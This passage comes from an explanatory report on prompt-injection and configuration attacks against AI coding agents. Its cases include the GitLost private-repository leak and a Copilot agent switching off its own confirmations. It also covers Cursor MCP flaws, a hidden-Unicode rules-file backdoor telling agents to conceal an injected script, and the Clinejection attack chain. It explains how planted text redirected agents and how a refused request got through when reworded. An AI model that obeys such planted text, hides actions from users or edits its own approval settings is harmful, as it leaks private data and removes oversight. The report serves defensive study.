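Ruth's labelling workflow couldn't have leaked her forecasting code this way, because its token only gives access to Tidebook. Giving it the token from her laptop would have made such a leak possible.

The agent posted the private README in its reply below the issue, where anyone could read it. The README contained little more than the repository's name and a short description. The agent also published the README of one public repository, and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the agent found no README in another.

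GitHub had designed the feature with such attacks in mind. Its *Under the hood* (2026), published four months earlier, assumes that an agent will try to read things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has. The agent therefore works in an isolated container, without direct access to credentials, and can only propose changes. After it finishes, other programs check the type and number of proposed changes, moderate the content, and remove secrets.

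Several of these protections limited the damage in Noma's test. The agent couldn't modify the private repository, for instance, and could post only a comment, but that was enough to leak the file. MCP Directory examined the workflow's configuration and found that it restricted the type of action but not its content. The README contained no password or key for a secret filter to remove, and nothing checked whether the comment's text came from another repository.

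GitHub's guardrails refused the request for the private file when it was made on its own, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). The researchers tried variations until one that began with "Additionally" succeeded. Expert Insights says the model mistook that request for a continuation of its existing task. MCP Directory instead blames a separate job that scans the agent's proposed output. Many headlines featured the word, but one success after repeated attempts doesn't show how reliably it works or that it caused the success.

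Developers who commented on the public test objected that the researchers had caused the problem themselves. They had created a token with access to private repositories and given it to an agent that answers public issues, although GitHub's documentation advises users to grant only the access a workflow needs. MCP Directory agrees that this was the cause, but replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests. It expects some real organisations to have a similar configuration, since one broad token is more convenient than many narrow ones.

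Both sides have a point. GitHub's set-up instructions from February 2026 offered "All repositories" as an option alongside selected ones, so it was easy to choose a broad token, but nobody in this exchange had counted how many projects did. An organisation could use Agentic Workflows without giving its agent access to private repositories. Levi's claim, quoted in The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, that an attacker needed only to open an issue at an organisation that uses the feature and wait, is therefore too broad. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) had also announced in June that the workflows could run on the built-in token, which removed one reason for storing a personal token.

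GitHub knew about the finding before Noma published it on 6 July. Noma had suggested that GitHub's documentation include a warning about sharing keys between repositories, but The Next Web reported that GitHub hadn't added one and hadn't answered questions from The Register. MCP Directory found no CVE and no change to the code. Kiteworks reported in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub later updated its documentation, while Noma maintained that the underlying design flaw remained.

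Noma had tested the attack only on its own repositories. Two months later, Cross (2026) wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that nobody had reported a confirmed case of real-world exploitation. A successful attack would leave a public comment, so an affected organisation could discover it, but only if somebody noticed that the comment contained private text.

### A test outside GitHub and GitLab

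Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. In July 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security showed that a pull request there could make a reviewer's agent attack other projects. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security vendor Secure.com, describes the attack.

The attacker hid instructions in an HTML comment in a pull request's description. When a reviewer asked an agent to review the change, Microsoft's MCP server passed along the hidden comment with the visible text. Such an agent acts with the developer's permissions (Underhill, 2026, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*). It opened a confidential wiki page in another project, which the attacker had no right to see, and posted the contents as a comment on the attacker's pull request. It also started an automated job in that project. The attacker had instructed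 it to leave all this out of its summary for the reviewer. Manifold got the attack to work with two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

Microsoft had a partial safeguard called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model. The server applied it to wiki pages and the output of automated jobs, but not to pull request descriptions. Manifold's test therefore doesn't show whether spotlighting would have prevented the attack. Microsoft acknowledged the report, but had released neither a fix nor a CVE when *Invisible Ink* appeared on 22 July.

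The attacker in this case needed contributor access to one project, so he wasn't a complete outsider. That will often be true on Azure DevOps. Microsoft's *Sprint 258 Update* announced that new organisations would no longer be able to create public projects, and recommended GitHub for those. The most likely attackers are therefore colleagues, contractors or people using a stolen account. This kind of leak requires an agent that can read more than the attacker can. The case shows that it can happen on another platform, and between two private projects as well as from a private one to a public one.

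### What the leaks had in common

In each of these attacks, a single session met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Levi explains GitLost in the same terms in the DevOps.com article *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*.

The attacks differed most in how the private data got out. One agent opened a pull request, others posted comments, and Duo's answer leaked it through an image that the browser requested. After GitLab blocked the image, rogerace soon found that a review comment could leak the data instead. Agents can also publish private material without any attacker. Glow's *PixelLeak* identified more than 13,000 internal images that developers' agents had posted publicly on GitHub.

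Ordinary permission checks didn't catch the leaks because GitHub checks each action separately. Ruth's token allows her agent to read the forecasting code and to write in Tidebook's public repository, so both actions pass. Neither check covers whether the text the agent writes came from the code it read. Ruth knows what to keep private when she does both jobs herself, but her agent may get its idea of what to publish from a stranger's issue.

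GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a check that would connect the two actions. GitHub Next is the company's research group, and its method gives data a secrecy label that records where it came from. An agent must carry a private repository's label in order to read from it. It may then write only to places that carry all of the agent's own labels, a condition that can be written as

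*S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(destination),

where *S* is the set of secrecy labels. If Ruth's agent carries the label of the forecasting repository, it can't write to a public issue, because the issue lacks that label. GitHub Next said that Agentic Workflows already tracked private data in this way but didn't yet stop it from reaching unauthorised places. That statement was online before Noma published GitLost, which leaked a file through exactly this gap.

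## How did repository text change coding agents' settings and standing instructions?

In the GitHub and GitLab leaks, the agents sent data out through channels they already had. Other attacks from 2025 and 2026 changed an agent's configuration, usually on a programmer's own computer. They turned off the agent's requests for approval, gave it a new program to start, or added to its standing instructions. Several let the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, which can do far more damage than leaking one repository.

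### Settings that arrive with the code

If Ruth wants to use somebody's mapping library in Tidebook, she clones its repository, which copies the whole project into a folder on her laptop. Besides the code she wants to work on, the folder may contain files that configure her editor and her agent, and the library's authors wrote those too.

Programmers keep settings in the project so that everyone on a team runs the same tests and follows the same conventions. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, reads settings and tasks from the project's `.vscode` folder. A task can run a script, and a setting can name a program for the editor to start. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* warns that everyone who clones a repository receives its tasks and could unknowingly run a malicious one.

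MCP servers make this more dangerous. Each entry in an MCP configuration file names a server and gives the command and arguments that the agent's software runs to start it. The command can be any program, so whoever writes the entry decides what runs on the computer with the user's full permissions.

| Files in the project folder | What they normally do | What an attacker could use them for |
|---|---|---|
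| `.vscode/settings.json` | Adjust the editor for this project | Naming a malicious program for the editor to start or, until August 2025, turning off Copilot's confirmations |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | Define build and test steps | Running a script |
| `.cursor/mcp.json`, `.mcp.json` | List MCP servers | Starting any program as a "server" |
| `.claude/settings.json` | Configure Claude Code | Approving those servers or particular tool calls in advance |
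| `.cursor/rules`, `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` | Give the agent standing instructions | Misleading the agent in every session |

A malicious settings file used to have to come with the repository or be written by a person. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) point out that agents break the assumption that people write these files and review them in the usual way. If Ruth clones a harmless repository, an issue her agent reads months later can lead it to create a malicious settings file there.

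### How Copilot turned off its own confirmations

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot's agent in Visual Studio Code normally asked for confirmation before running a terminal command, but it edited project files without asking and wrote the changes to disk immediately. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a project setting that an attacker would want to change because it turned off all of Copilot's confirmations. The setting was experimental, but the standard version of the editor included it, so a victim didn't need to have opted into anything.

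The attack went as follows:

1. The user asked Copilot about a source file that contained planted instructions.
2. Copilot added the setting to the project's settings file, which it could create if none existed.
3. The setting took effect at once.
4. Copilot ran a terminal command without asking. In the demonstration the command opened the calculator, a customary harmless way to prove that an attacker could have run anything.

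The blog's demonstration used text in a source file because that was easiest to test. According to the blog, an issue, a web page or a tool's output could carry the same instructions. An outsider might therefore have been able to attack a maintainer by planting instructions in an issue that the maintainer asked Copilot to look at, although the blog didn't demonstrate this. Copilot lacked a safeguard requiring confirmation before it edited the file that controls confirmations.

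A version written in invisible characters also worked several times, but less reliably. Models often refuse such text, and the editor usually marks the unusual characters.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, later said it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August updates. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzouk, had found it independently.

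When Microsoft asked for more information, Embrace The Red found other files that Copilot could change to do similar damage. Copilot could write to the tasks file or add a fake MCP server. Developers often use several agents in the same folder, so Copilot could also edit another agent's settings to extend the list of commands that agent runs without asking. Fixing the confirmation setting alone would have left these routes open. Embrace The Red also suggested that malware could copy the planted instructions into the victim's other projects and spread to everyone who cloned them, but it only described this possibility.

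### How Cursor started a program before anyone approved it

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, made by Anysphere. In July 2025 the research group Aim Labs told Anysphere about a flaw in how the editor handled MCP configuration. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) explains that Cursor started any new MCP server as soon as its entry appeared in the configuration file.

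Aim Labs demonstrated the flaw, CVE-2025-54135, with Slack, a workplace chat service. The victim had connected Cursor to Slack through an MCP server, and the attacker posted a message in a public channel. When the agent fetched the message, it led the agent to "improve" the MCP configuration by adding what looked like a tool for summarising Slack. Cursor immediately ran the command in the new entry. The command only created an empty file, but the attacker could have chosen a different one.

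The flaw therefore lay in how Cursor treated its own configuration, and any text that reached the agent might exploit it, whether or not it came from a repository. Abu lists issue trackers among the possible sources. An outsider could post an issue more easily than a Slack message, but Aim Labs published no test using an issue.

Cursor showed the user the edit and let them accept or reject it, but the choice came too late because the edit was already on disk.

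Writing an edit before the user approves it hardly matters for ordinary code. If Ruth's agent writes a wrong correction to the Brest table and she rejects it, the editor restores the old numbers, usually before anything has used the wrong ones. But a configuration file can take effect before the user decides. Cursor wrote the new entry, detected it and ran its command while the user was still deciding. Rejecting the edit could remove the entry but couldn't undo what the command had done.

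The early write to Copilot's settings removed the need for later approvals. A user who reversed the change a minute later might still have been too late, because the agent could already have run a command.

Approval prevents such attacks only if the software waits for the user's decision before applying an edit. Visual Studio Code now has a separate approval for edits to sensitive files, but its *Secure development with AI in VS Code* still warns that edits may already have been saved by the time a user reviews them.

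### Two accounts of the same flaw

Abu writes that in CVE-2025-54135 the agent changed the user's home-directory MCP file, which applies to every project. The flaw's official CVE entry, MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), instead concerns the MCP file inside the project folder.

The accounts also disagree about how the approval step failed. According to MITRE's entry, Cursor required approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file whose name begins with a dot, often a configuration file) but not to create one. If so, the attack would work only in a project that had no MCP file yet. In Abu's account, an existing file would have offered no protection, because Cursor ran the command even if the user rejected the edit.

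Abu gives the fixed version as 1.3, but MITRE lists every version before 1.3.9 as affected. AhnLab's *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)* lists 1.2.1 and earlier as affected and 1.3.9 as the patch, which leaves the status of versions between those two unclear. A cautious user would have installed 1.3.9, since all three accounts imply that it contains the fix.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Aim Labs published its post on 1 August 2025, and SC Media couldn't find an advisory on Cursor's security page when it covered the story. Cursor may also have fixed the problem in stages, since it merged a first patch on 8 July, a day after the report. In both accounts, the agent could add a program to Cursor's configuration without the user's effective consent.

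### Later variants

Cursor began asking for confirmation whenever its agent tried to change certain sensitive files. Brett Gustafson, a researcher at the security company Lakera, found that the check was case-sensitive, while file names on Windows and macOS by default are not. Planted text could therefore make the agent write to a protected file under a differently capitalised name. Cursor treated this as a new, unprotected file and didn't ask, but the operating system wrote to the protected file. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) lists versions up to 1.6.23 as affected, and Cursor 1.7 made the check case-insensitive.

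Lakera concluded that safeguards should consider the intent behind an action rather than the name of a file. That may be a sensible goal, but this flaw was an ordinary mistake in comparing file names, and a routine correction fixed it.

In December 2025, Marzouk published about 30 flaws in AI code editors and add-ons under the name "IDEsaster". (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for running and testing programs.) The Hacker News (2025) reported that the affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed and Cline, and that 24 of the flaws had received CVE numbers. Marzouk was most surprised that several attack methods worked against every AI editor in the study, which makes the flaws hard to attribute to one vendor's carelessness.

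According to Marzouk, vendors add an agent to an existing editor without considering how an attacker might use the editor's older features, which they regard as "inherently safe" because they have existed for years. A setting that names a program to run was less of a concern when only the user could change it, but it became a way to attack the user once an agent could change it on a stranger's instructions.

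Some later attacks did not rely on the settings files. In January 2026, Pillar Security disclosed CVE-2026-22708, which affected Cursor users who let the agent automatically run commands from an approved list. According to Docker, some commands built into the shell ran without approval, even though they weren't on the list. An attacker could plant text in a README or an issue comment that led the agent to use these commands to change environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit from the shell. An ordinary command that the developer then approved could run the attacker's code.

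In July 2026, Pillar published more attacks that relied on files, this time in a series on agents running in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. Cohen and colleagues tested Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most cases, the agent stayed within its limits and wrote a file that a program outside the sandbox later trusted.

In one case, Cursor's agent wrote a configuration file for hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in an agent's work. The file was in the `.claude` folder, which belongs to a competing product, but Cursor read it and ran the command outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-48124, in version 3.0.0. In another case, Antigravity's agent wrote a `.vscode` task that the editor later ran automatically. Google accepted the report as valid but lowered its rating because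 the attack was difficult to carry out. An attacker would need to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a repository containing planted instructions.

People often trust unfamiliar repositories because they generally have to before they can run the code. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises users to treat files changed by a sandboxed agent like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. This is good advice, but following it means reviewing hidden configuration files as well as the code the user asked for.

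### How agents load rules files

A repository's owner can add a file before anyone clones the project, so the owner doesn't need to get an agent to write it. Rules files are convenient for this because agents automatically look for them by name and location.

Cursor's *Rules* explains that the editor keeps a project's rules alongside its code, in the `.cursor/rules` folder, and also accepts a plain AGENTS.md file. A rule's author decides whether it applies in every conversation, when the agent considers it relevant, when the work involves a certain type of file, or only when the user mentions it. Cursor puts the contents of an applicable rule at the start of the model's context. An attacker would presumably make a rule apply to every conversation.

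Some agents also load files that programmers wrote for other products. Snowflake's *Instruction files* lists `CLAUDE.md` and `.cursorrules` among the filenames the company's coding agent recognises. One malicious file can therefore reach users of several agents.

Unlike an MCP entry or a settings file, a rules file can't start a program or turn off confirmations by itself. Its advantage to an attacker over an issue is that the agent loads it whatever the user's task is. Anthropic advises users to write specific, concise instructions because Claude follows those more consistently, and an attacker could do the same. How often an agent follows a malicious rules file depends on the model and the wording, among other things.

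### The Rules File Backdoor

Karliner (2025) showed in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* how a rules file can corrupt the code an agent writes. Karliner worked on the attack at Pillar Security, which called it the Rules File Backdoor.

The researchers wrote a rule that appeared to contain harmless advice on writing web pages but also contained instructions in invisible, zero-width Unicode characters. In the hidden text, they told the agent to add a script from the attacker's website to any page it wrote, presented this as a security requirement, and told the agent not to mention the script to the user. When a user asked Cursor for a simple web page, the agent added the script and did not mention it in its reply. Pillar recorded the same attack with GitHub Copilot.

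The main victims would be the people who use the resulting software. If Tidebook's rules file contained such an instruction, the malicious script would run in the browsers of sailors looking up tides. The instruction would also affect everyone who worked on Tidebook with an agent that loaded it, in every session until someone removed it. A fork would usually copy the instruction too.

A project's owner can plant such a rule directly. An outsider can propose it in a pull request. Karliner found that GitHub's review pages didn't show the hidden characters, so a maintainer might accept the file without noticing them. An attacker can also publish the rule in an online collection where programmers share rules, or include it in a template for new projects.

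Karliner describes the attack as virtually invisible, which is true of the rule. But the script appears in the web page's code, and a programmer who reads the new file may spot it. This would be fairly easy in the demonstration's short page and much harder in a change of several hundred lines. Pillar's videos show that the attack can work, but not how often it does.

Both vendors initially declined to treat the reported problem as a vulnerability in their products. Cursor replied on 6 March 2025 that the risk was the users' responsibility, and held this position after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub answered that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. But on 1 May, GitHub (2025) added a warning to its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text, and referred readers to Pillar's research. The warning helps people who view the file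 on github.com, but it doesn't stop an agent from loading the file and wouldn't flag a misleading rule written in visible text.

### Approval of a name in Cursor

Four days after Aim Labs published the flaw it had found in Cursor, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, described another in *CVE-2025-54136*. Cursor asked users to approve a project's MCP entry the first time they opened the project, but it tied the approval only to the entry's name. Someone could later change the command under that name, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again.

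Suppose a co-maintainer of Tidebook adds an entry named "tide-checker" whose command prints a single word. Ruth sees nothing wrong with it and approves it. A month later, someone steals the co-maintainer's account and replaces the command. Cursor runs the replacement when Ruth's copy of the project updates, and again every time she opens the project. Check Point used this method to open a remote shell, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

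This attack works without a model reading or following any text, so it isn't prompt injection. It requires write access to a shared repository, so an outsider would first have to get both versions of the file merged or take over a member's account. The missing safeguard was a check that the command was still the one the user had approved.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3 on 29 July 2025, 13 days after Check Point's report, but didn't mention the fix in its release notes. In Check Point's tests after the fix, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new request for approval. Tenable, another security company, said that before disclosure, attackers had not exploited either this flaw or the one Aim Labs found.

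### A repository that looked clean

A README can do similar damage without any configuration file if the user asks an agent to set up the project. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a README so that they didn't show on GitHub's page. When a user asked Cursor to clone the project and help set it up, the hidden text could lead the agent to steal login keys and run commands that Cursor was supposed to block.

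In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, published an attack that didn't need hidden instructions. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, they built a repository from ordinary-looking parts. The setup notes listed two steps, installing the project's requirements and then initialising it. Until someone initialised it, the program stopped with an error message that included the command to run. That command started a setup script, which looked up a text record in the DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, and ran its contents as a command.

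The developer gave Claude Code the link and asked it to get the project running. The agent installed the requirements, tried the program and got the error. It then ran the command the message recommended, as a human programmer probably would have. The script fetched the attacker's command, which opened a remote shell under the developer's account. The attacker could read any passwords and keys stored in the developer's environment. The developer saw only two routine lines about the setup.

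An attacker could publish such a repository and spread the link through a job advertisement, a tutorial or a chat message, as Hall and Engelbrecht suggest. The attacker can also replace the command at any time by editing the DNS record, without changing the repository.

They go too far in arguing that the repository contains no malicious code and that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack. The final command was elsewhere, but the setup script openly fetched text from the internet and ran it, which a careful reviewer would find suspicious. The agent could also have read the script before running it.

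SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* describes the method as indirect prompts hidden in a repository, and 0DIN calls it indirect prompt injection. It is a borderline case because the setup notes contained no instructions outside the user's task, and a person who followed them by hand would also have lost control of the computer. The agent made the attack easier because it went from the error to the suggested fix without giving anyone a reason to stop and look.

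0DIN recommends that agents show users what a setup command will do, including the contents of any script it runs and anything that script downloads. Its demonstration used one repository and one agent, so it doesn't show how often other agents would run the script or whether some would flag it as suspicious.

### Who is responsible for a trusted folder?

Code editors faced a version of this problem before they had agents. In 2021, Microsoft introduced Workspace Trust, which used a dialog to ask users whether they trusted a folder's authors before the editor ran anything in it. If users say yes, their tools work normally. Otherwise the folder stays in Restricted Mode, where users can read and edit the code but the editor disables or limits features that might run it. Visual Studio Code (2021) acknowledged that the dialog was large and appeared for every new folder. Today, new folders open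 in Restricted Mode by default, with a banner instead of the dialog.

Restricted Mode now also disables agents. This protects Ruth while she looks around an unfamiliar library, but her agent can't help her set it up until she trusts the folder. Once she does, the project's MCP servers can start without a separate prompt. Visual Studio Code therefore advises users to check the tasks, hooks and server commands before trusting a folder, when the editor's agent is still disabled and can't help.

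Vendors use this decision to divide responsibility. Anthropic set out its position in response to *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI on Claude Code and three similar tools. Adversa AI had built a repository that contained an MCP entry and a settings file approving it. When the user opened the folder in Claude Code and confirmed that they trusted it, the entry's "server" started with the user's full permissions, before the model had done anything.

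Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability because, in its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to its whole configuration, including any MCP servers. It had fixed an earlier flaw that let servers start before the user had agreed to trust the folder, but it considers a server that starts afterwards to be working as intended.

There are good reasons for this position. Programmers have always taken a risk when they run a stranger's code, and an ordinary build script can do as much damage as an MCP server. The user also knows things that the vendor can't, such as whether a project comes from a colleague or from an unsolicited job offer. Asking about each file separately would add to the approval requests that heavy users already struggle to check.

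Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that users can't consent to something the dialog doesn't mention. Older versions of Claude Code warned that a project's MCP file could run code, and let users trust the folder while keeping its MCP servers off. Version 2.1 replaced this with a general question about whether the user created or trusts the project. The new dialog also says Claude will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", but an MCP server can read files anywhere the user can, including login keys stored outside the project.

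Adversa AI compared the command-line versions of four products:

| Tool | Does the trust dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

All four could start a project's servers once the user accepted. Adversa AI also found that Claude Code's warnings were inconsistent. If a project's settings would turn off the agent's permission checks, the user sees a separate red warning with refusal preselected. A setting that approves all of the project's MCP servers triggers no such warning, even though those servers can run without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the system, and that the extra warning is an additional layer of defence for one of them.

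Adversa AI also points to three flaws that Anthropic fixed between October 2025 and March 2026. In the first, servers started before the trust dialog. In the second, a project's settings could redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker, and in the third, they could skip the dialog. Adversa AI argues that Anthropic should review every setting a project can supply instead of correcting them one report at a time. Anthropic's distinction explains why it fixed the first and third flaws, since both got around the user's decision.

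The argument from trust is most convincing for the 0DIN repository, where a user asked an agent to run a stranger's code and it did. It is weaker for the Rules File Backdoor, because the user may have looked at the rule without being able to see what it contained. It doesn't apply to the Copilot attack if the planted text comes from an issue. Ruth trusts her own Tidebook folder because she wrote what is in it. That doesn't mean she trusts Tomas, but his issue could lead her agent to change the settings in that folder.

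A decision to trust a project also goes out of date, because Ruth makes it once and other people keep changing the project. Cursor addressed this for MCP entries in July 2025, when it began asking for approval again after every change. In March, however, it had treated hidden text in rules files as its users' responsibility. Cursor may have been distinguishing commands that the editor itself runs from text that only influences a model, but both can lead to malicious code.

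After finding ways around Cursor's list of blocked commands, security researchers Mustafa Naamneh and Micah Gold of the company Backslash told The Hacker News that organisations were responsible for putting guardrails around their agents. Their advice not to rely on built-in protections doesn't imply that vendors needn't improve them.

A more informative dialog would help with some of these attacks. Gemini CLI's list gives a careful user something to check, but an attacker chooses the server's name, and Adversa AI notes that it could be as ordinary as "linter", the usual word for a program that checks code for mistakes. The user would also have to see and understand the command. Even that wouldn't have stopped the 0DIN attack, which didn't use an MCP server and took its final command from a record outside the repository.

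## What happens when an agent runs on outsiders' posts without a person present?

A trust dialog works only if somebody is there to read it. When Tomas opens an issue while Ruth is asleep, her labelling agent starts on one of GitHub's servers, reads the issue and acts on it without anyone approving its tool calls. The only limits on the agent are the ones Ruth set weeks earlier in the workflow file.

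An automated workflow builds the agent's prompt from the maintainer's instructions and the outsider's post, often by pasting in the post's title and body. The agent can then use any tools the workflow allows, which may include a shell. Either the agent posts its answer itself, or a later step in the workflow acts on that answer.

The job also has credentials, including GitHub's built-in token and an API key, which is a password for the paid service that runs the model. Projects store such keys as secrets, which are encrypted settings that GitHub passes to workflows that reference them. An agent with a shell can often find the job's credentials, and if it can also comment on a public issue, it can publish them.

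### Which events give a workflow secrets

GitHub has two main events for pull requests, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`. They differ in how far GitHub trusts the workflow.

When the `pull_request` event triggers a workflow, GitHub runs it with the contributor's changes applied. A contributor could therefore edit the workflow file in their fork to send themselves every credential the run receives. To prevent this, GitHub gives runs from forks a read-only token and, by default, none of the project's other secrets. Runs from a branch inside the repository do get those secrets, but creating such a branch requires write permission.

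A `pull_request_target` run uses the project's own version of the workflow, which Tomas can't change, so it can have the project's secrets and a token with write permission. Maintainers use this event to label or answer strangers' pull requests. It becomes dangerous if the workflow runs code from Tomas's fork or passes his text to an agent that can run commands.

| Event | Whose version of the workflow runs | Built-in token | Other secrets |
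|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` from a fork | The contributor's | Read-only | GitHub withholds them by default |
| `pull_request_target` | The project's | May have write permission | The workflow can use them |
| New issue or comment | The project's | May have write permission | The workflow can use them |

An AI reviewer needs an API key to reach its model, but a workflow triggered by `pull_request` doesn't receive that key when the change comes from a fork. A maintainer who wants an agent to review strangers' changes therefore has a reason to choose `pull_request_target`. There is no similarly restricted event for issues, so an agent that labels them, like Ruth's, always runs with its key.

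In December 2025, the security company Aikido described a group of flaws in such workflows under the name PromptPwnd. According to Wang and colleagues, text in issues, pull requests or commits reached agents that could run shell commands or edit the repository, and an attacker could use the agents to leak secrets or make unauthorised changes. The same month, the makers of a popular coding agent added a workflow with this flaw to their own repository.

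### Cline's issue-triage agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in a code editor or on the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Code read each new issue and wrote a first response. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes how a security researcher could obtain the credentials for publishing Cline, starting with the title of an issue.

The workflow let any GitHub user start the agent, pasted the issue's title into the prompt, and gave the agent a shell. Willison (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the right title could therefore trick Claude into running any command.

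Cline had restricted the job in other ways. Its token could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change any code, and the only other secret it received was the API key for Claude. The attack got around these limits in several steps:

1. The attacker opened an issue whose title looked like an error message and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address began with the name of Cline's repository but led to a version that the attacker had prepared in a fork.
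2. The agent installed the package with npm, the standard tool for distributing JavaScript programs. A package can contain a script that npm runs automatically during installation, so the attacker's program ran without the model ever seeing its contents.
3. The program filled the repository's cache with junk. A cache keeps files from one workflow run for later ones, so that jobs don't have to download the same components each time. When it exceeds 10 gigabytes, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused longest.
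4. The program saved tampered files under the names that Cline's nightly release workflow would look for.
5. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow fetched the tampered files and ran them. This workflow held the credentials for publishing Cline.

The cache connected two jobs that Cline had otherwise kept separate. Any workflow that runs on a project's main branch can read the same cache and add to it, even if its token has few permissions. The triage job couldn't overwrite or delete entries itself, but it could make GitHub delete them by adding too many. Khan notes that this became much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began clearing an overfull cache immediately instead of once a day.

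Cline's credentials for publishing experimental nightly versions gave the same access as those for its ordinary releases. Microsoft's extension store and its open alternative, OpenVSX, tie a publishing token to the publisher, and Cline published both versions under one identity. On npm, the token belonged to a package that Cline used for both kinds of release.

Khan tested the planted title in a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. Once the attacker's program was running, the remaining steps did not depend on the model and were the same as in an ordinary attack on an automated build system.

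### Five weeks without a reply

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan sent further messages on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, including one to Cline's chief executive, but received no reply beyond an automatic ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

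This stopped new attacks but did nothing about credentials that someone might already have stolen. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for Cline's npm and OpenVSX accounts. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing tokens and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. According to its post-mortem, staff had checked a page that showed no active tokens for the organisation, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

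At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was an added installation script that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. The security company StepSecurity noticed the release within 14 minutes because a user account had published it instead of the usual automated workflow (Likhith, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, 2026). The compromised version stayed available for about eight hours before Cline released a clean one and marked 2.3.0 as a version to avoid. Cline's code editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected.

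Khan and Cline both blame the flaw on the open trigger, the shell and the shared cache, and Cline accepts that it ignored the report until the report became public. They disagreed at first about the danger. Cline told Khan on 10 February that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure, but Khan had already explained that the nightly credentials could publish a production release directly. The person who published 2.3.0 used those credentials to bypass maintainer approval.

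### How much of the attacker's route is known

Neither account proves how the token was stolen. Cline describes what an attacker could have done with the triage agent, then says that a third party used the token. Khan calls the triage workflow "the most obvious path" for the earlier tampering but does not claim to know that it was the one used.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used an AI tool to investigate and recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account called glthub-actions, with a lowercase L in place of the first i, had opened the issue in Cline's repository on 28 January. The issue's title contained an instruction for the agent to install a package from the account's own fork. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

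| Step | Evidence | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Someone planted instructions for the triage agent | The archived issue | Established |
| The agent ran the attacker's program | The title copied one of Khan's tests, but Bargury couldn't recover the program | Likely |
| Someone tampered with the release workflow's cache | Nightly runs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Cacheract, a tool Khan had published for such attacks | Likely |
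| The attacker got the npm token from a nightly run | The failed runs, and the anonymous email to Khan | Likely |
| Someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline's advisory and post-mortem | Established |
| The same person planted the issue and published the package | Bargury's report connects them, but no direct evidence does | Open |

Bargury's report attributes the whole attack to glthub-actions with high confidence, but the working notes behind it, in mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leave open whether someone else had obtained the stolen token and published the package.

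The attacker probably learned the method from Khan's tests. Khan had tested planted titles in a public copy of Cline's repository from 2 January, and confirmed to Bargury that this copy had been public "until recently". Anyone following Khan's activity on GitHub could have seen a working attack more than a month before the flaw became public. Khan later said, in an update quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, that the tests never touched Cline's own repository.

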